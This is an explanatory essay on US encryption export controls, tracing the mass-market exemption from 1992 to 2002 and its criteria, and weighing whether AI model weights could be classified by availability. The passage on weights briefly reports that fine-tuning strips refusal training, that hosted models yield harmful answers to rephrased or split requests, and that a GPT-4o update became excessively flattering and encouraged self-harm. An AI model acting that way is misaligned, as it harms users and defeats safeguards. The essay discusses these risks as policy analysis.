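# Mass-market exemptions in encryption export rules, and classifying AI model weights by availability

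## What export controls are and what "available" can mean

Export controls are government rules on what may leave the country, where it may go and who may have it. The main civilian export controls in the United States are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both military and civilian uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them.

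Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s, the US government began exempting widely sold encryption products from export licensing under what is called the mass-market exemption. The exemption at first covered only products below a limit on strength, but from 2002 it covered products of any strength. A similar idea has since come up for the weights of AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. In January 2025 the government issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which contained the first US export control on weights, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. The rule tied that control to the best openly released model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It rescinded the rule in November 2026, according to National Law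 Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Both the exemption and the rule depend on what is already "available", and people use that word for at least four different things.

### From the control list to a license

An exporter first classifies an item by finding the entry that describes it on the government's control list. Each entry has a five-character code called an export control classification number (ECCN). In 5D002, the code for controlled encryption software, 5 stands for the category that includes information security, D for software and 002 for the particular entry. According to BIS's *Classify your item*, the exporter can ask the manufacturer for the code, work it out alone or request an official ruling. An item that falls under the EAR but matches no entry gets the label EAR99. Most items are EAR99 and usually need no license, according to the International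 Trade Administration, another Commerce Department agency.

The exporter can use the code to look up why BIS controls the item (for example, national security or anti-terrorism) and which destinations require a license for that reason. The buyer's identity and the intended use can also affect whether a license is required. The exporter may need no license, may need one but qualify for a license exception (a standing permission to ship under stated conditions), or may have to apply for an individual license.

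Under *Part 740*, the section of its regulations on license exceptions, BIS can revoke an exception without notice and order a shipment already on its way to turn back. But it can't use this power to recall a file that someone abroad has already copied.

A controlled item can still be legal to export, often without a license. Mass-market encryption software, classified under entry 5D992.c, is controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. The seller can ship it to most destinations with neither a license nor a license exception, but may still have to send BIS a classification request or a yearly report. Some everyday products have long had the same status. *Easy Guide to Encryption Export Controls* (Denning and Baugh, 1999) lists antivirus software, data compression and cash machines as subject to anti-terrorism controls but not requiring a license.

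Most encryption products under 5D002, the strict entry, can still go to most destinations through a license exception called ENC once the exporter has done the paperwork. BIS notes that no level of encryption is "unexportable" under ENC. The mass-market exemption moves a product off the strict entry, so for most destinations the seller no longer depends on a permission that BIS could withdraw.

### Key length

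Early limits on mass-market encryption restricted key length. A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1. If the cipher has no hidden flaw, an attacker who lacks the key can only try possible keys one after another, and each added bit doubles the number to try. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 2^56, about 72 quadrillion, which is 2^16 or 65,536 times as many.

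In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) estimated how long attackers with different budgets would need to find an encryption key. US policy at the time generally limited exportable mass-market software to 40-bit keys. They estimated that an attacker with $10,000 worth of off-the-shelf programmable chips would find a 40-bit key in 12 minutes on average. A 56-bit key would take the same attacker about a year and a half, because there are 65,536 times as many possible keys. An attacker with $300,000 for custom chips would need 0.18 seconds for the 40-bit key and 3 hours for the 56-bit key.

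Their paper also explains why a fixed key length makes an awkward legal limit. Strong encryption takes hardly more computing than weak encryption, so manufacturers have no technical reason to sell the weak kind. The computing power that a given sum could buy was doubling about every 18 months, and each doubling cancels one bit of protection, so Blaze and colleagues allowed 14 extra bits to cover the next 20 years. A key length fixed by regulation therefore provides slightly less security every year. Key length also sets only an upper limit on security, since a badly designed cipher can be broken by a shortcut however long its keys are.

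A *capability test* bases control on what an item can do, or on a measurable stand-in for that, such as key length. An *availability test* bases control on how widely people can already get the item or its equivalent. US encryption rules apply a capability test first, then an availability test. For example, a messaging app with 256-bit keys starts out under the stricter entry, 5D002, because it uses cryptography to keep data confidential and its keys exceed BIS's current 56-bit threshold. If it also meets the mass-market criteria in the control list's Cryptography Note, it moves to 5D992.c.

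### Weights, open and closed

A trained AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a description of how to combine them, called the architecture. Anyone who has both, and enough computing power, can run the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. If a model is closed-weight, the developer keeps the weights and gives customers *hosted access*: they send requests through an app or a programming interface to the developer's or a cloud company's servers, which return the answers.

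A user who has the weights file can do things that a customer of a hosted model cannot. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers protect hosted models partly with filters that sit outside the model and block harmful requests or answers. A user who runs the weights can leave these filters out. The user can also *fine-tune* the model, which means changing its weights by training it further on a small set of new examples. A hospital might do this to adapt a general model to its own records, but fine-tuning can also remove a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough to do this.

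That paper opposes restrictions on open weights, and it makes a fair objection here. Many companies sell fine-tuning as a service on their closed models, and Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that the attack worked on OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as on the open-weight Llama-2. Restricting weights would not prevent attacks through these services. Users can also sometimes get harmful answers from hosted models just by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The difference between open and closed weights is therefore smaller than it first appears, but it remains, because a host can check who its customers are, watch what they do and close an account, and nobody can do that for a downloaded copy.

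Weights also have no good equivalent of key length. Model size is one candidate, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) treats it as a proxy that is no longer reliable, though it still carries some information because much larger models are often more capable. Fine-tuning makes capability harder to measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include what the model could do after malicious fine-tuning. A capability test for weights has to estimate that before release, whereas an examiner can read a key length off the product's specification. This difficulty is a large part of why a test based on how weights are distributed looks attractive.

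### Four things "available" can mean

**Published to all.** eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines software or technology as "published" under the EAR when someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website counts. Publication generally takes the material outside the EAR, with exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let machines make firearms. Recipients hold a complete copy, which they may pass on and nobody can recall.

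The nearest case among AI models is an open-weight release with no limits on redistribution. (If the developer's terms forbid redistribution, the fit with the legal definition is less clear, even though anyone can download the model.) OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If OpenAI stopped distributing it, every existing copy would still run. Similarly, an update to an open-weight model helps only if its users choose to install it, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes.

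Encryption software can be available because it is **sold to the public at retail**. The buyer of a boxed or downloaded program holds a working copy. The seller's terms usually forbid giving it to others, so a program sold in every shop can still fall outside the definition of "published". The seller can stop selling and updating the program but cannot take back copies already sold. For AI, the equivalent would be weights that a company sells to anyone to run on their own machines.

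For the mass-market exemption, "available" means sold at retail. Encryption items move to a different control-list entry "based on the way they are sold", according to BIS's *Mass market (Section 740.17)*. Suppose two companies sell programs with the same cipher. One sells from a website to anyone with a credit card, while the other negotiates each contract and turns some customers away. The first program is a natural candidate for mass-market treatment and the second probably is not, although both would protect an adversary equally well. BIS considers the quantity sold, but only alongside price, sales channels, the typical customer and the skill a user needs, so a large number of copies is not enough to qualify a program. The factors do not include whether a foreign company makes an equally good product.

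An item is **obtainable from foreign sources** when suppliers outside the controlling country offer comparable items. Export officials call this *foreign availability*. The government weighing the control has usually never had authority over the foreign product, so it cannot recall it, and its own exporters may have sent nothing abroad. The argument for relaxing a control on this ground is that the control loses domestic sellers business and denies the buyer little.

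That argument requires judging whether the foreign item is comparable. Key length gives a rough comparison of two ciphers without known flaws, but a comparison of two AI models depends on which tasks are chosen. Casper and colleagues cite a lag of 6 to 12 months between open-weight models and the closed frontier, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives several months, but both figures compare open models with closed ones regardless of where they were developed. They indicate how soon the public can download something near the frontier, not whether a foreign developer supplied it. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, was available both to the public and from a foreign supplier, which is one reason people confuse the two meanings.

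**Usable as a hosted service.** Hundreds of millions of people could use a model this way without any of them holding a copy. A customer has an account and keeps the answers the model has returned, but the host can withdraw or change the model for everyone overnight. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI returned GPT-4o to an earlier version after outside testers found that an April update had made it excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. It is legally disputed whether giving a foreign customer this kind of access is an export.

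A hosted model may therefore be the most widely used AI product in a country and also the easiest to withdraw, while no one can withdraw an open-weight model that has been downloaded a few thousand times. The hosted model would count as more available under a rule based on the number of users, but less available under a rule based on what a government can still control.

### Distribution in place of capability

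For most consumer encryption above 56 bits, the entry that applies now depends on how a company sells the product rather than on the strength of the cipher. The central question for AI is whether model weights could likewise be classified by how they are distributed instead of by what the model can do, and what the drawbacks would be.

The case for classifying model weights by availability is practical. Officials can check whether a file is on a public website far more easily than they can establish what the model might do in hostile hands, and requiring a license for something everyone already has achieves little. The drawback is that an availability test could exempt a model from controls, however capable it is, once it was distributed widely enough, and publishing the weights, which makes the model available, cannot be undone. Retail encryption software could not be recalled either, so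 irreversibility alone does not distinguish the two cases. If the encryption precedent fails for weights, it will be because of what a copy lets its holder do and how much the holder can change that copy.

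## How retail encryption software was freed from licensing, 1992 to 2002

Until the 1990s, US export law classed nearly all encryption as a munition, alongside weapons. The State Department licensed munitions, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised it on encryption. A company had to apply for each license, naming the product and the customer.

Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain why this procedure suited software badly. Approval took weeks or months, often longer than a business would spend choosing a computer system. A publisher that sold through wholesalers and shops could not name its final buyers. The law also let officials block an export they judged militarily unwise, even when the buyer could get something similar elsewhere.

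Over the next ten years the government freed retail encryption software from licensing in steps. The table gives the longest key a mass-market program could have at each step, and what a seller could do with a stronger product. *Key recovery* means designing a product so that officials with legal authority can decrypt the text without the user's help.

| From | Longest key in mass-market software | Stronger products |
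|---|---|---|
| July 1992 | 40 bits | Individual license from the State Department |
| December 1996 | 40 bits | 56 bits for companies that promised to work on key recovery; any length for products that had it |
| December 1998 | 56 bits | Any length for certain customers, such as banks |
| January 2000 | 64 bits | Any length for "retail" products, which stayed under the strict list entry |
| June 2002 | No limit | |

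### Forty bits

The first step was a compromise on July 17, 1992, when the Bush administration agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, to let companies export mass-market programs that used either of RSA Data Security's ciphers RC2 and RC4. According to Reason magazine's *Code Words* (1992), the NSA wanted a narrow measure to head off a bill by Representative Mel Levine of California that would have let companies export any commercially available encryption program.

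The condition was a key of at most 40 bits, Garfinkel reported in *NSA allows encryption*. The State Department would continue to refuse exports of mass-market programs that used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's own 56-bit cipher. Two programs sold in the same store at the same price could therefore be treated differently, with only the one using weaker encryption allowed for export.

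Garfinkel estimated that one computer running 100 million instructions a second would need a year to break a 40-bit message. The director of system software at NeXT, a computer maker, told him that a few hundred of its workstations could do it in a day. Diffie and Landau doubt that the NSA liked the 40-bit limit any better than the critics did. Interception equipment must identify messages worth recording within a fraction of a second, and even weak encryption prevents this. If a few percent of the world's traffic had used 40-bit keys, the NSA would have had serious trouble sorting it.

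### Trading key length for key recovery

The government also looked for a way to read encrypted messages regardless of key length. In 1993 it moved to replace DES with Clipper, an 80-bit cipher whose keys federal agencies would hold, but few adopted it.

In the fall of 1996 the Clinton administration tried again, this time offering export permission as an inducement. Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's control list. The Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), renamed BIS in 2002, set out the terms in the Federal Register (1996). Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could be released from the strict encryption controls after a single review, which BXA might finish in seven days.

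To export 56-bit products, a company had to submit a business plan showing how it would develop or market products with key recovery. It had to renew its permission every six months, and renewal depended on meeting the plan's milestones. The offer ran for two years, to the end of 1998. Products that already had key recovery could be exported at any key length, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. This exception shows that the government was worried about messages it could not read and used key length as a rough measure of that.

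A National Research Council panel had already recommended looser export controls in the summer of 1996, in a study of encryption policy that Congress had requested. The panel, 13 of whose 16 members held security clearances, also concluded that products containing DES should be easy to export.

In September 1998, before the two-year bargain was due to end, Vice President Gore announced that companies could export 56-bit products without a key-recovery plan. BXA put this into effect on December 31. Under the terms in the Federal Register (1998), a seller whose 40-bit mass-market program had already passed review could increase the key length to 56 bits without another review. BXA also created License Exception ENC, which allowed exports of stronger products to banks, insurers, health providers and online merchants in listed countries.

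Under these permissions, for example, a foreign online merchant could use American encryption to take orders and payments, but not for general messaging. By then, according to Diffie and Landau, users around the world had come to expect 128-bit keys.

### A ceiling for other countries

Some other countries had been applying an availability test with no limit on key length. The members of COCOM, the Cold War body that coordinated Western export controls, had agreed on a blanket exemption for mass-market and public-domain software called the General Software Note, according to Digital Data Security, a New Zealand company that sold encryption tools.

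In December 1998 the United States persuaded its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 33-country successor to COCOM, to remove encryption from that note. A new Cryptography Note exempted mass-market encryption products, including hardware, but only up to 64 bits. Members also agreed to stop controlling any encryption of 56 bits or less. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) calls removing encryption from the old note "essential to close loopholes".

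The 64-bit limit was looser than the one American sellers already faced, but it was a new restriction for sellers in countries that had applied the old note to encryption. Wassenaar members write their own national rules, however, and Diffie and Landau point out that some had never restricted encryption exports, so it was unclear whether those members would start.

### The retail category

On September 16, 1999, the Clinton administration announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to private customers after a technical review. The policy covered every country except seven that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism, according to the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (1999). The Attorney General and the Deputy Secretary of Defense took part in the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg*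 (1999), so the departments whose work strong encryption could hinder most were publicly supporting the change.

The Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) put the policy into force on January 14, 2000, with its *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). Mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits moved to the lighter list entries, 5D992 for software and 5A992 for hardware. Above 64 bits, BXA created a category for "retail" products, which it defined as widely available, based on factors such as sales volume and distribution methods. Retail products could use keys of any length and be exported to any customer, including foreign governments, but they stayed under the strict entries, 5D002 and 5A002. Other strong encryption could be exported to private customers, but sales to governments required a license.

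Unlike products that had left the list entry, retail products still depended on a license exception, and their sellers had to report some sales afterwards. Sellers also needed a ruling from BXA that a product counted as retail. These reviews were supposed to take 30 days but could take two months or more, according to *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon*, a guide for exporters by the law firm WilmerHale. If BXA had not responded after 30 days, the seller could start shipping to private customers but not to governments.

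A foreign manufacturer that built a retail component into its own product remained under US re-export rules, though mass-market components could be exempt if they made up a small enough share of that product.

Diffie and Landau explain that officials turned to distribution because strength had not worked as a way to separate military from civilian encryption. Classifying by strength was much like classifying guns by caliber, which works because civilians have little use for artillery. But a bank that transfers a billion dollars needs a cipher as good as one that protects a top-secret message. The new rules depended instead on who was buying and how the product was sold. Individuals and small companies could get strong encryption fairly freely, while equipment for large communications networks, the main target of American interception, did not count as retail.

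### Europe, and the end of the ceiling

In June 2000 the European Union announced the end of encryption export controls among its members and close trading partners. The United States announced similar changes on July 17 and put them into force on October 19 (Federal Register, 2000). American companies could then ship almost any encryption product to the 15 EU members and eight other countries as soon as they filed a review request. They no longer had to wait 30 days or treat government customers differently. This permission did not cover codebreaking products. Sellers of mass-market products of up to 64 bits could also classify them as soon as they had sent BXA a description, without waiting for a reply.

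According to Koops's *Crypto Law Survey*, the Wassenaar members then deleted the 64-bit limit from the Cryptography Note at their meeting of November 30 and December 1, 2000. The United States followed a year and a half later. Before it did, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea within weeks.

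On June 6, 2002, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) first made mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits eligible for the lighter entries. Once a seller had filed for review, it could ship immediately to the EU and the eight other countries, and after 30 days to most of the rest of the world. It did not have to report its sales afterwards. The bureau kept the retail category for products that met the retail criteria but not the mass-market criteria.

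For ten years, a program had needed both wide distribution and a short enough key to get mass-market treatment. After 2002, wide distribution was enough to move it to the less restrictive entry, and key length affected only the procedure before export. Sellers could export mass-market products of 64 bits or less as soon as they notified BIS, but products with longer keys needed a review first.

### What the license figures show

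The Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) processed 1,749 license applications for encryption in fiscal 1999, which ended two weeks after the September announcement. According to its *2000 Foreign Policy Report*, BXA approved 1,517 applications, worth about $3.7 billion, denied 20, and returned 212 without action. It also processed 351 requests to classify products as mass-market. The previous year was similar, with 1,575 approvals and 13 denials out of 1,753 applications, according to *Encryption*, an earlier BXA annual report.

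Only about 1 percent of companies that applied for a license in fiscal 1999 were formally refused. But the refusal rate doesn't measure the controls' full effect, because a company that expected trouble could leave strong encryption out of its product and never apply.

Diffie and Landau think many American computer companies sold their weaker, exportable version to everyone, including Americans. The typical company made more than half its sales abroad, and a separate, stronger version for the home market would have cost money and made it obvious to foreign customers that theirs was inferior.

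The 351 mass-market requests are also hard to compare with the 1,749 applications, because a successful request freed every later copy of the program, and some licenses covered unlimited quantities for a whole class of customers, such as banks. Neither number measures how much encryption was exported. BXA did not report how many of the 351 requests succeeded, or why it returned the 212 applications.

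### Published source code

Programmers write and read source code, which other software turns into object code that a computer can run. In 1996 BXA did not control printed encryption source code, but it did control the same code on a disk or online, even if anyone could download it. Most other software was exempt once it was published. President Clinton's order justified treating encryption software differently because of what it does when a computer runs it, regardless of any ideas the code might also convey.

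Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the code of a new cipher online and refused to apply for a license. He sued instead, arguing that the requirement violated his First Amendment right to free speech. A federal district court agreed that source code was speech. It struck down the State Department's licensing rules and later the Commerce Department's.

In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals panel upheld that decision by two votes to one. According to the Congressional Research Service, the majority saw the license requirement as a *prior restraint*, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. Such a rule is lawful only if any restraint lasts for a specified time, courts can review it quickly, and the censor must go to court and carry the burden of proof. The export rules set no firm deadlines for deciding appeals or settling disputes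 between agencies, and an applicant who lost could not go to court. The dissenting judge thought source code was closer to conduct than to speech, since the great majority of people use it to protect their messages rather than to express ideas.

On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's case and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. In January 2000, after the new regulations came out, it sent the case back to the original three judges. The next month the Commerce Department reportedly told Bernstein that he could post his code. Diffie and Landau believe that the new regulations spared the government a possible defeat in the Supreme Court. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left open whether national security could still justify controls.

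Arguments from availability did less well in court. In *Karn v. Department of State*, the plaintiff wanted to export a disk of encryption code that he could already export as a book. He argued that the ciphers on the disk were widely available in other countries. The district court declined to weigh this argument because it considered the harm from spreading encryption a foreign policy question for the President to judge.

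Under the January 2000 regulations, people could post source code online with keys of any length and without a review. They had to email BXA the web address, or a copy of the code, by the time they posted it, but they did not have to screen who downloaded it. At first, the simplest version of this route covered only code whose authors asked for no license fee or royalty on products others built with it. BXA extended the route to free object code in October 2000, and BIS dropped the condition about fees in 2002. A company that built public code into a private program still had to use the ordinary routes to export that program.

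This was the only route on which making encryption public was enough to export it without a license, whatever its strength, two years before the strength limit on mass-market encryption ended. The code was still subject to the regulations, so the person who posted it was using a license exception, and the government received a notice.

### Why the government gave way

Several explanations are in circulation, and each fits some of the steps better than others.

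Successful attacks on short keys help explain why the limit on key length rose. *Encryption and U.S. Law* recounts that in mid-1995 two independent groups broke 40-bit keys from the export version of the Netscape web browser, using many machines and days of work. The cost estimates that Blaze and colleagues published the next year made 40-bit keys look even weaker. But this weakness can't explain why the government removed the limit altogether, because it gives an agency that wants to read foreign messages no reason to release longer keys.

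While the key recovery policy lasted, the export limit gave companies a reason to build key recovery into their products. The limit also influenced what Americans could buy. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that the government did not limit encryption at home, but most companies did not want to pay for two versions of a product. The administration had less to gain from keeping the limit at 56 bits after key recovery failed and it dropped the required plans in 1998.

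Online commerce created the demand, and Diffie and Landau name the internet as the most conspicuous cause. The regulations support this view, since BXA relaxed the rules first for banks, then for insurers, health providers and online merchants. Once ordinary businesses were trading online, a list of approved kinds of customer no longer made much sense, and in January 2000 BXA merged these permissions into one for all private customers. Commerce Secretary William Daley spoke of adjusting the rules to "marketplace realities" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000). The growth of online commerce seems to be the best explanation for why the rules were loosened, but it doesn't explain the timing.

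Pressure from Congress may explain why the administration loosened the controls. In 1999 a House bill to loosen them, the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act, gained 258 co-sponsors, well over half of the House. Five committees had reported it, though two of them had made it much more restrictive. Diffie and Landau think the administration gave in to avoid a law that would have limited its options. A news report from the time, reposted on the Information Security News mailing list, was more skeptical. Opponents in the Senate could have blocked the bill, and President Clinton had threatened to veto it. (If every member voted, overriding a veto would have taken 290 House votes, more than the number of co-sponsors.) The report suggested Gore's presidential campaign as another possible motive, and Diffie and Landau also note that Gore needed Silicon Valley's support.

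Litigation best explains the treatment of source code. The September 1999 announcement came four months after the *Bernstein* decision, and the Commerce Department then loosened the source-code rules further before January. The case may have mattered for other products too. The Ninth Circuit judges had refused to separate the source-code rules from the rest of the encryption regulations, so a final defeat could have invalidated more than the source-code controls. However, this evidence is mostly about timing, and companies and privacy groups had also criticized the draft regulations.

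Foreign competition explains the 1999 change less well than the industry's complaints suggest, but it explains the later changes well. In *Encryption*, BXA rejected the claim that controls were eroding American companies' lead, arguing that American products were better and dominated the market. It also admitted that few customers checked a cipher's quality before buying, and that some foreign sellers used the US controls in their advertising. By January 2000 BXA was promising that American exporters would not lose out if the EU loosened its rules, and it kept that promise in October. The 2002 change likewise followed a decision by the Wassenaar members.

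Diffie and Landau also describe a motive inside the government. The military wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but manufacturers would not put strong encryption in it unless they could also sell it abroad.

The government relaxed its controls because it had become too difficult to keep refusing, though it never concluded that strong encryption was harmless. In its *2000 Foreign Policy Report*, BXA still warned that terrorists and drug smugglers could use strong encryption, and still held that export controls could be very effective. The SAFE Act, as introduced, would have barred the Commerce Secretary from reimposing controls on encryption already free of them. The administration changed the regulations before the House could vote, giving sellers much of what the bill offered while keeping the power to reimpose controls.

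## How a product is tested against the mass-market criteria

An exporter first checks whether the strict entries, 5A002 for hardware and 5D002 for software, cover the product. BIS says they don't cover a program that uses cryptography only to check passwords or digital signatures, so such a program doesn't need the mass-market exemption.

If a strict entry does cover the product, the exporter looks for features that rule out the exemption. BIS's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, the text of the license exception for encryption, sets apart several kinds of product for closer control, including high-capacity network equipment, products customized for governments, tools for breaking into networks, and digital forensics tools. None of these can become a mass-market item, however widely a company sells it. For most other products, the outcome depends on the Cryptography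 Note.

### The four conditions

In the version in the Federal Register (2002), which dropped the limit on key length, the strict entries do not cover an item that meets all four of these conditions:

1. The seller offers it to the general public "without restriction, from stock at retail selling points". The sale can take place over the counter, by mail order, by telephone or electronically.
2. The user cannot easily change what its cryptography does.
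3. The supplier designed it so that users can install it without substantial further support.
4. The exporter will give its own government, on request, whatever details officials need to check the first three conditions.

The first condition requires the most judgment. BIS considers price, quantity, sales channels, the typical customer, the skill a user needs and any "exclusionary practices" of the supplier, such as turning some buyers away. Its guidance includes no minimum sales figure, maximum price or method for weighing these factors against each other. Most mass-market items are consumer products, but a product sold only to businesses can also qualify.

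The best guide to "substantial support" in the third condition is the rules of January 2000, which used the same phrase for retail products. The Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) took it to mean a service contract, or other significant help from the vendor beyond the minimum the product needs to work, and did not count calls to a help desk.

The fourth condition can require a lot of detail. In 2002, a company requesting review had to describe every cipher and key length in the product, the protocols it supported, and the measures that kept users from modifying the encryption. If the company had invented its own cipher, it had to hand over the source code. One copy of the request went to BIS and another to a coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters.

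The current Note covers components in a separate paragraph. According to BIS, a component qualifies if it is the same part that a manufacturer installs in an existing mass-market product, or an equivalent replacement. The component must not have information security as its main function or change or add to the product's encryption, and the supplier must not tailor its features to a customer. A Wi-Fi chip identical to the one inside a popular laptop could qualify under this paragraph.

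### The retail factors of 2000

The retail category that BXA created in January 2000 used a similar test, which shows what other factors an availability rule might include. BXA listed functionality, sales volume, distribution methods, how easily users could modify the product, and how much support it needed.

A product could count as generally available if shops independent of the manufacturer sold it in physical form, if the maker designed it specifically for individual consumers (regardless of how they got it), or if the maker sold it in large volume and without restriction by mail, telephone or the internet. Its cryptography also had to be hard for users to change, and the product could not need substantial support or be customized to a buyer's specification.

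BXA went further than the Cryptography Note by adding a clause that treated a product as retail if it was functionally equivalent to one already classified as retail. Suppose one company sold an encrypted email program in shops, while another sold a program with the same functions only through negotiated contracts. The second program would fail the ordinary retail test because of how it was sold, but it would qualify under the equivalence clause. BXA presumably reasoned that restricting the second program would achieve little if buyers could get the first one in a shop.

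The clause was still narrower than a test of foreign availability. A product had to be equivalent to one that BXA had reviewed and classified, so an equally good program from a foreign company was not enough. An equivalent product also gained only retail status, which left it under the strict entry. BIS kept the clause in 2002 and extended it to equivalents of mass-market products.

The current license exception has no retail category, and BIS does not list equivalence to another product among the factors for mass-market treatment. A company now has to show that its own product is generally available.

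### What passing changes

If a product meets the criteria, its classification changes from 5A002 to 5A992, or from 5D002 to 5D992. This removes the encryption item ("EI") and national security ("NS") controls, in BIS's terms, and leaves only anti-terrorism controls. The company can sell to most foreign governments as well as private customers, and it doesn't have to report individual sales.

The change also affects foreign companies that build the product into their own products. Under the Federal Register (2002) rule, a foreign-made product containing a reviewed mass-market item fell outside US export rules if controlled US content made up 25 percent or less of it. This exemption did not cover sales to embargoed or terrorist-supporting countries. It also did not cover items still controlled as "EI" unless BIS allowed it during its review.

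Mass-market software can stop being subject to the regulations if its owner makes it publicly available. BIS gives the example of a free smartphone app. The developer has to classify the app first, because until then it remains subject to the regulations even if anyone can download it.

A company that sells a mass-market product still needs a license for destinations under anti-terrorism controls, and embargoes and sanctions on particular people still apply. These restrictions could have been unworkable for a program on an open website, since the seller can't easily tell who is downloading it. The 2002 rule therefore provided that posting mass-market software where anyone could download it did not, by itself, mean that the seller knew of a prohibited export.

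For an ordinary product, passing the mass-market test makes less difference than it used to. If the product fails but has none of the features that call for closer control, the company can still classify it under the strict entry and export it under License Exception ENC without waiting for BIS. The company has to list the product in a yearly report, and its exports still depend on a license exception.

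### From government review to self-classification

In 2002, BIS introduced a 30-day review for mass-market products with longer keys. The review could take more than 30 days because BIS could put a request on hold, and days on hold did not count. Later rules removed most of this review work, though for a time they treated finished products and developers' tools differently.

| From | Finished mass-market product | Cryptographic library or toolkit |
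|---|---|---|
| June 2002 | 30-day review | 30-day review; general-purpose toolkits stayed under License Exception ENC |
| June 2010 | Registration and a yearly report | Registration and a BIS classification, with a 30-day wait |
| March 2021 | Self-classification, usually with no report | The same, if the library meets the mass-market criteria |

The main change was BIS's rule of June 2010, which let companies classify most mass-market products themselves and tell BIS afterwards. A BIS chart from that period, *Mass Market (742.15)*, lists the exceptions. Encryption chips, libraries and toolkits still needed a BIS classification, as did products with "non-standard" cryptography, which roughly means proprietary or unpublished ciphers. Mass-market products that used encryption only for short-range wireless connections needed no submission.

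The rules no longer include the registration step. In March 2021, BIS also dropped the classification request and the yearly report for most mass-market items, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Reduces Requirements Relating to Mass Market Encryption Items*. Toolkits sold on their own no longer needed either, according to McGinnis Lochridge's *BIS Relaxes Regulations*, but mass-market components and certain executable software still needed the yearly report. These changes did not apply to non-standard cryptography.

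The current text of License Exception ENC, last updated in February 2025, keeps this arrangement. It defines "executable software" narrowly, as software from a hardware component that the Note has already exempted, and excludes the complete software of a finished device. An ordinary consumer program therefore seems to need no yearly report.

BIS's guidance is less clear than the regulation. BIS's *License Exception ENC* tells exporters who classify their own products under the general provision to file a yearly report, and makes no exception for finished mass-market products. Another BIS page still tells companies to get a BIS classification for mass-market chips and software development kits, although the regulation now requires one only for chips and kits that fail the mass-market criteria or that use non-standard cryptography. The regulation is the law, and the guidance appears not to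 have been updated for the 2021 changes.

A cautious exporter can file the report anyway. It is a spreadsheet due by February 1 for the previous calendar year, and each product needs to be reported only once. An exporter who asks BIS to classify the product doesn't need to report it.

### Three products

Suppose a company sells a $40 program on its website that encrypts a laptop's disk with 256-bit keys. Anyone with a credit card can buy it. The program uses a published standard cipher that users can't replace, and it installs automatically. The company answers questions by email.

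The strict entry covers this program because it keeps data confidential with keys longer than 56 bits. But it has none of the features that rule out mass-market treatment, and it meets the first three conditions. As long as the company keeps the technical details and will supply them on request, it can classify the program as 5D992.c and start exporting the same day. The program's main purpose is encrypting data, but this counts against only components.

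A cryptographic library gives developers ready-made code to build into their own software. Its main function is information security, so it can't qualify as a component, but it can still qualify as a product in its own right.

The company could sell the library online at a fixed price, with standard ciphers that buyers can't alter and enough documentation for a programmer to install it without help. It would then have a good case for classifying the library under 5D992.c, with no review or yearly report. Using the library takes more skill than using the disk program, which counts against that classification, but BIS treats skill as one factor among several.

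If the company instead licenses the library through individual contracts, the library fails the first condition and stays under 5D002. The company must send BIS a technical questionnaire and wait 30 days before it can export to most countries, though it can ship immediately to a listed group of favored ones. After the wait, it can sell to any customer, including governments, in the countries that License Exception ENC covers. If the library lets users insert their own ciphers, it falls into a more restricted group, and the exception covers sales only to the favored countries.

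The company might also publish the library's source code for free. According to BIS, publicly available encryption source code is no longer subject to the regulations once the developer has sent any required notice.

Suppose a manufacturer sells a network appliance that links a company's offices over an encrypted virtual private network (VPN). Each unit can encrypt 1 gigabit of traffic per second with 256-bit keys, and the manufacturer's engineers configure it for each buyer.

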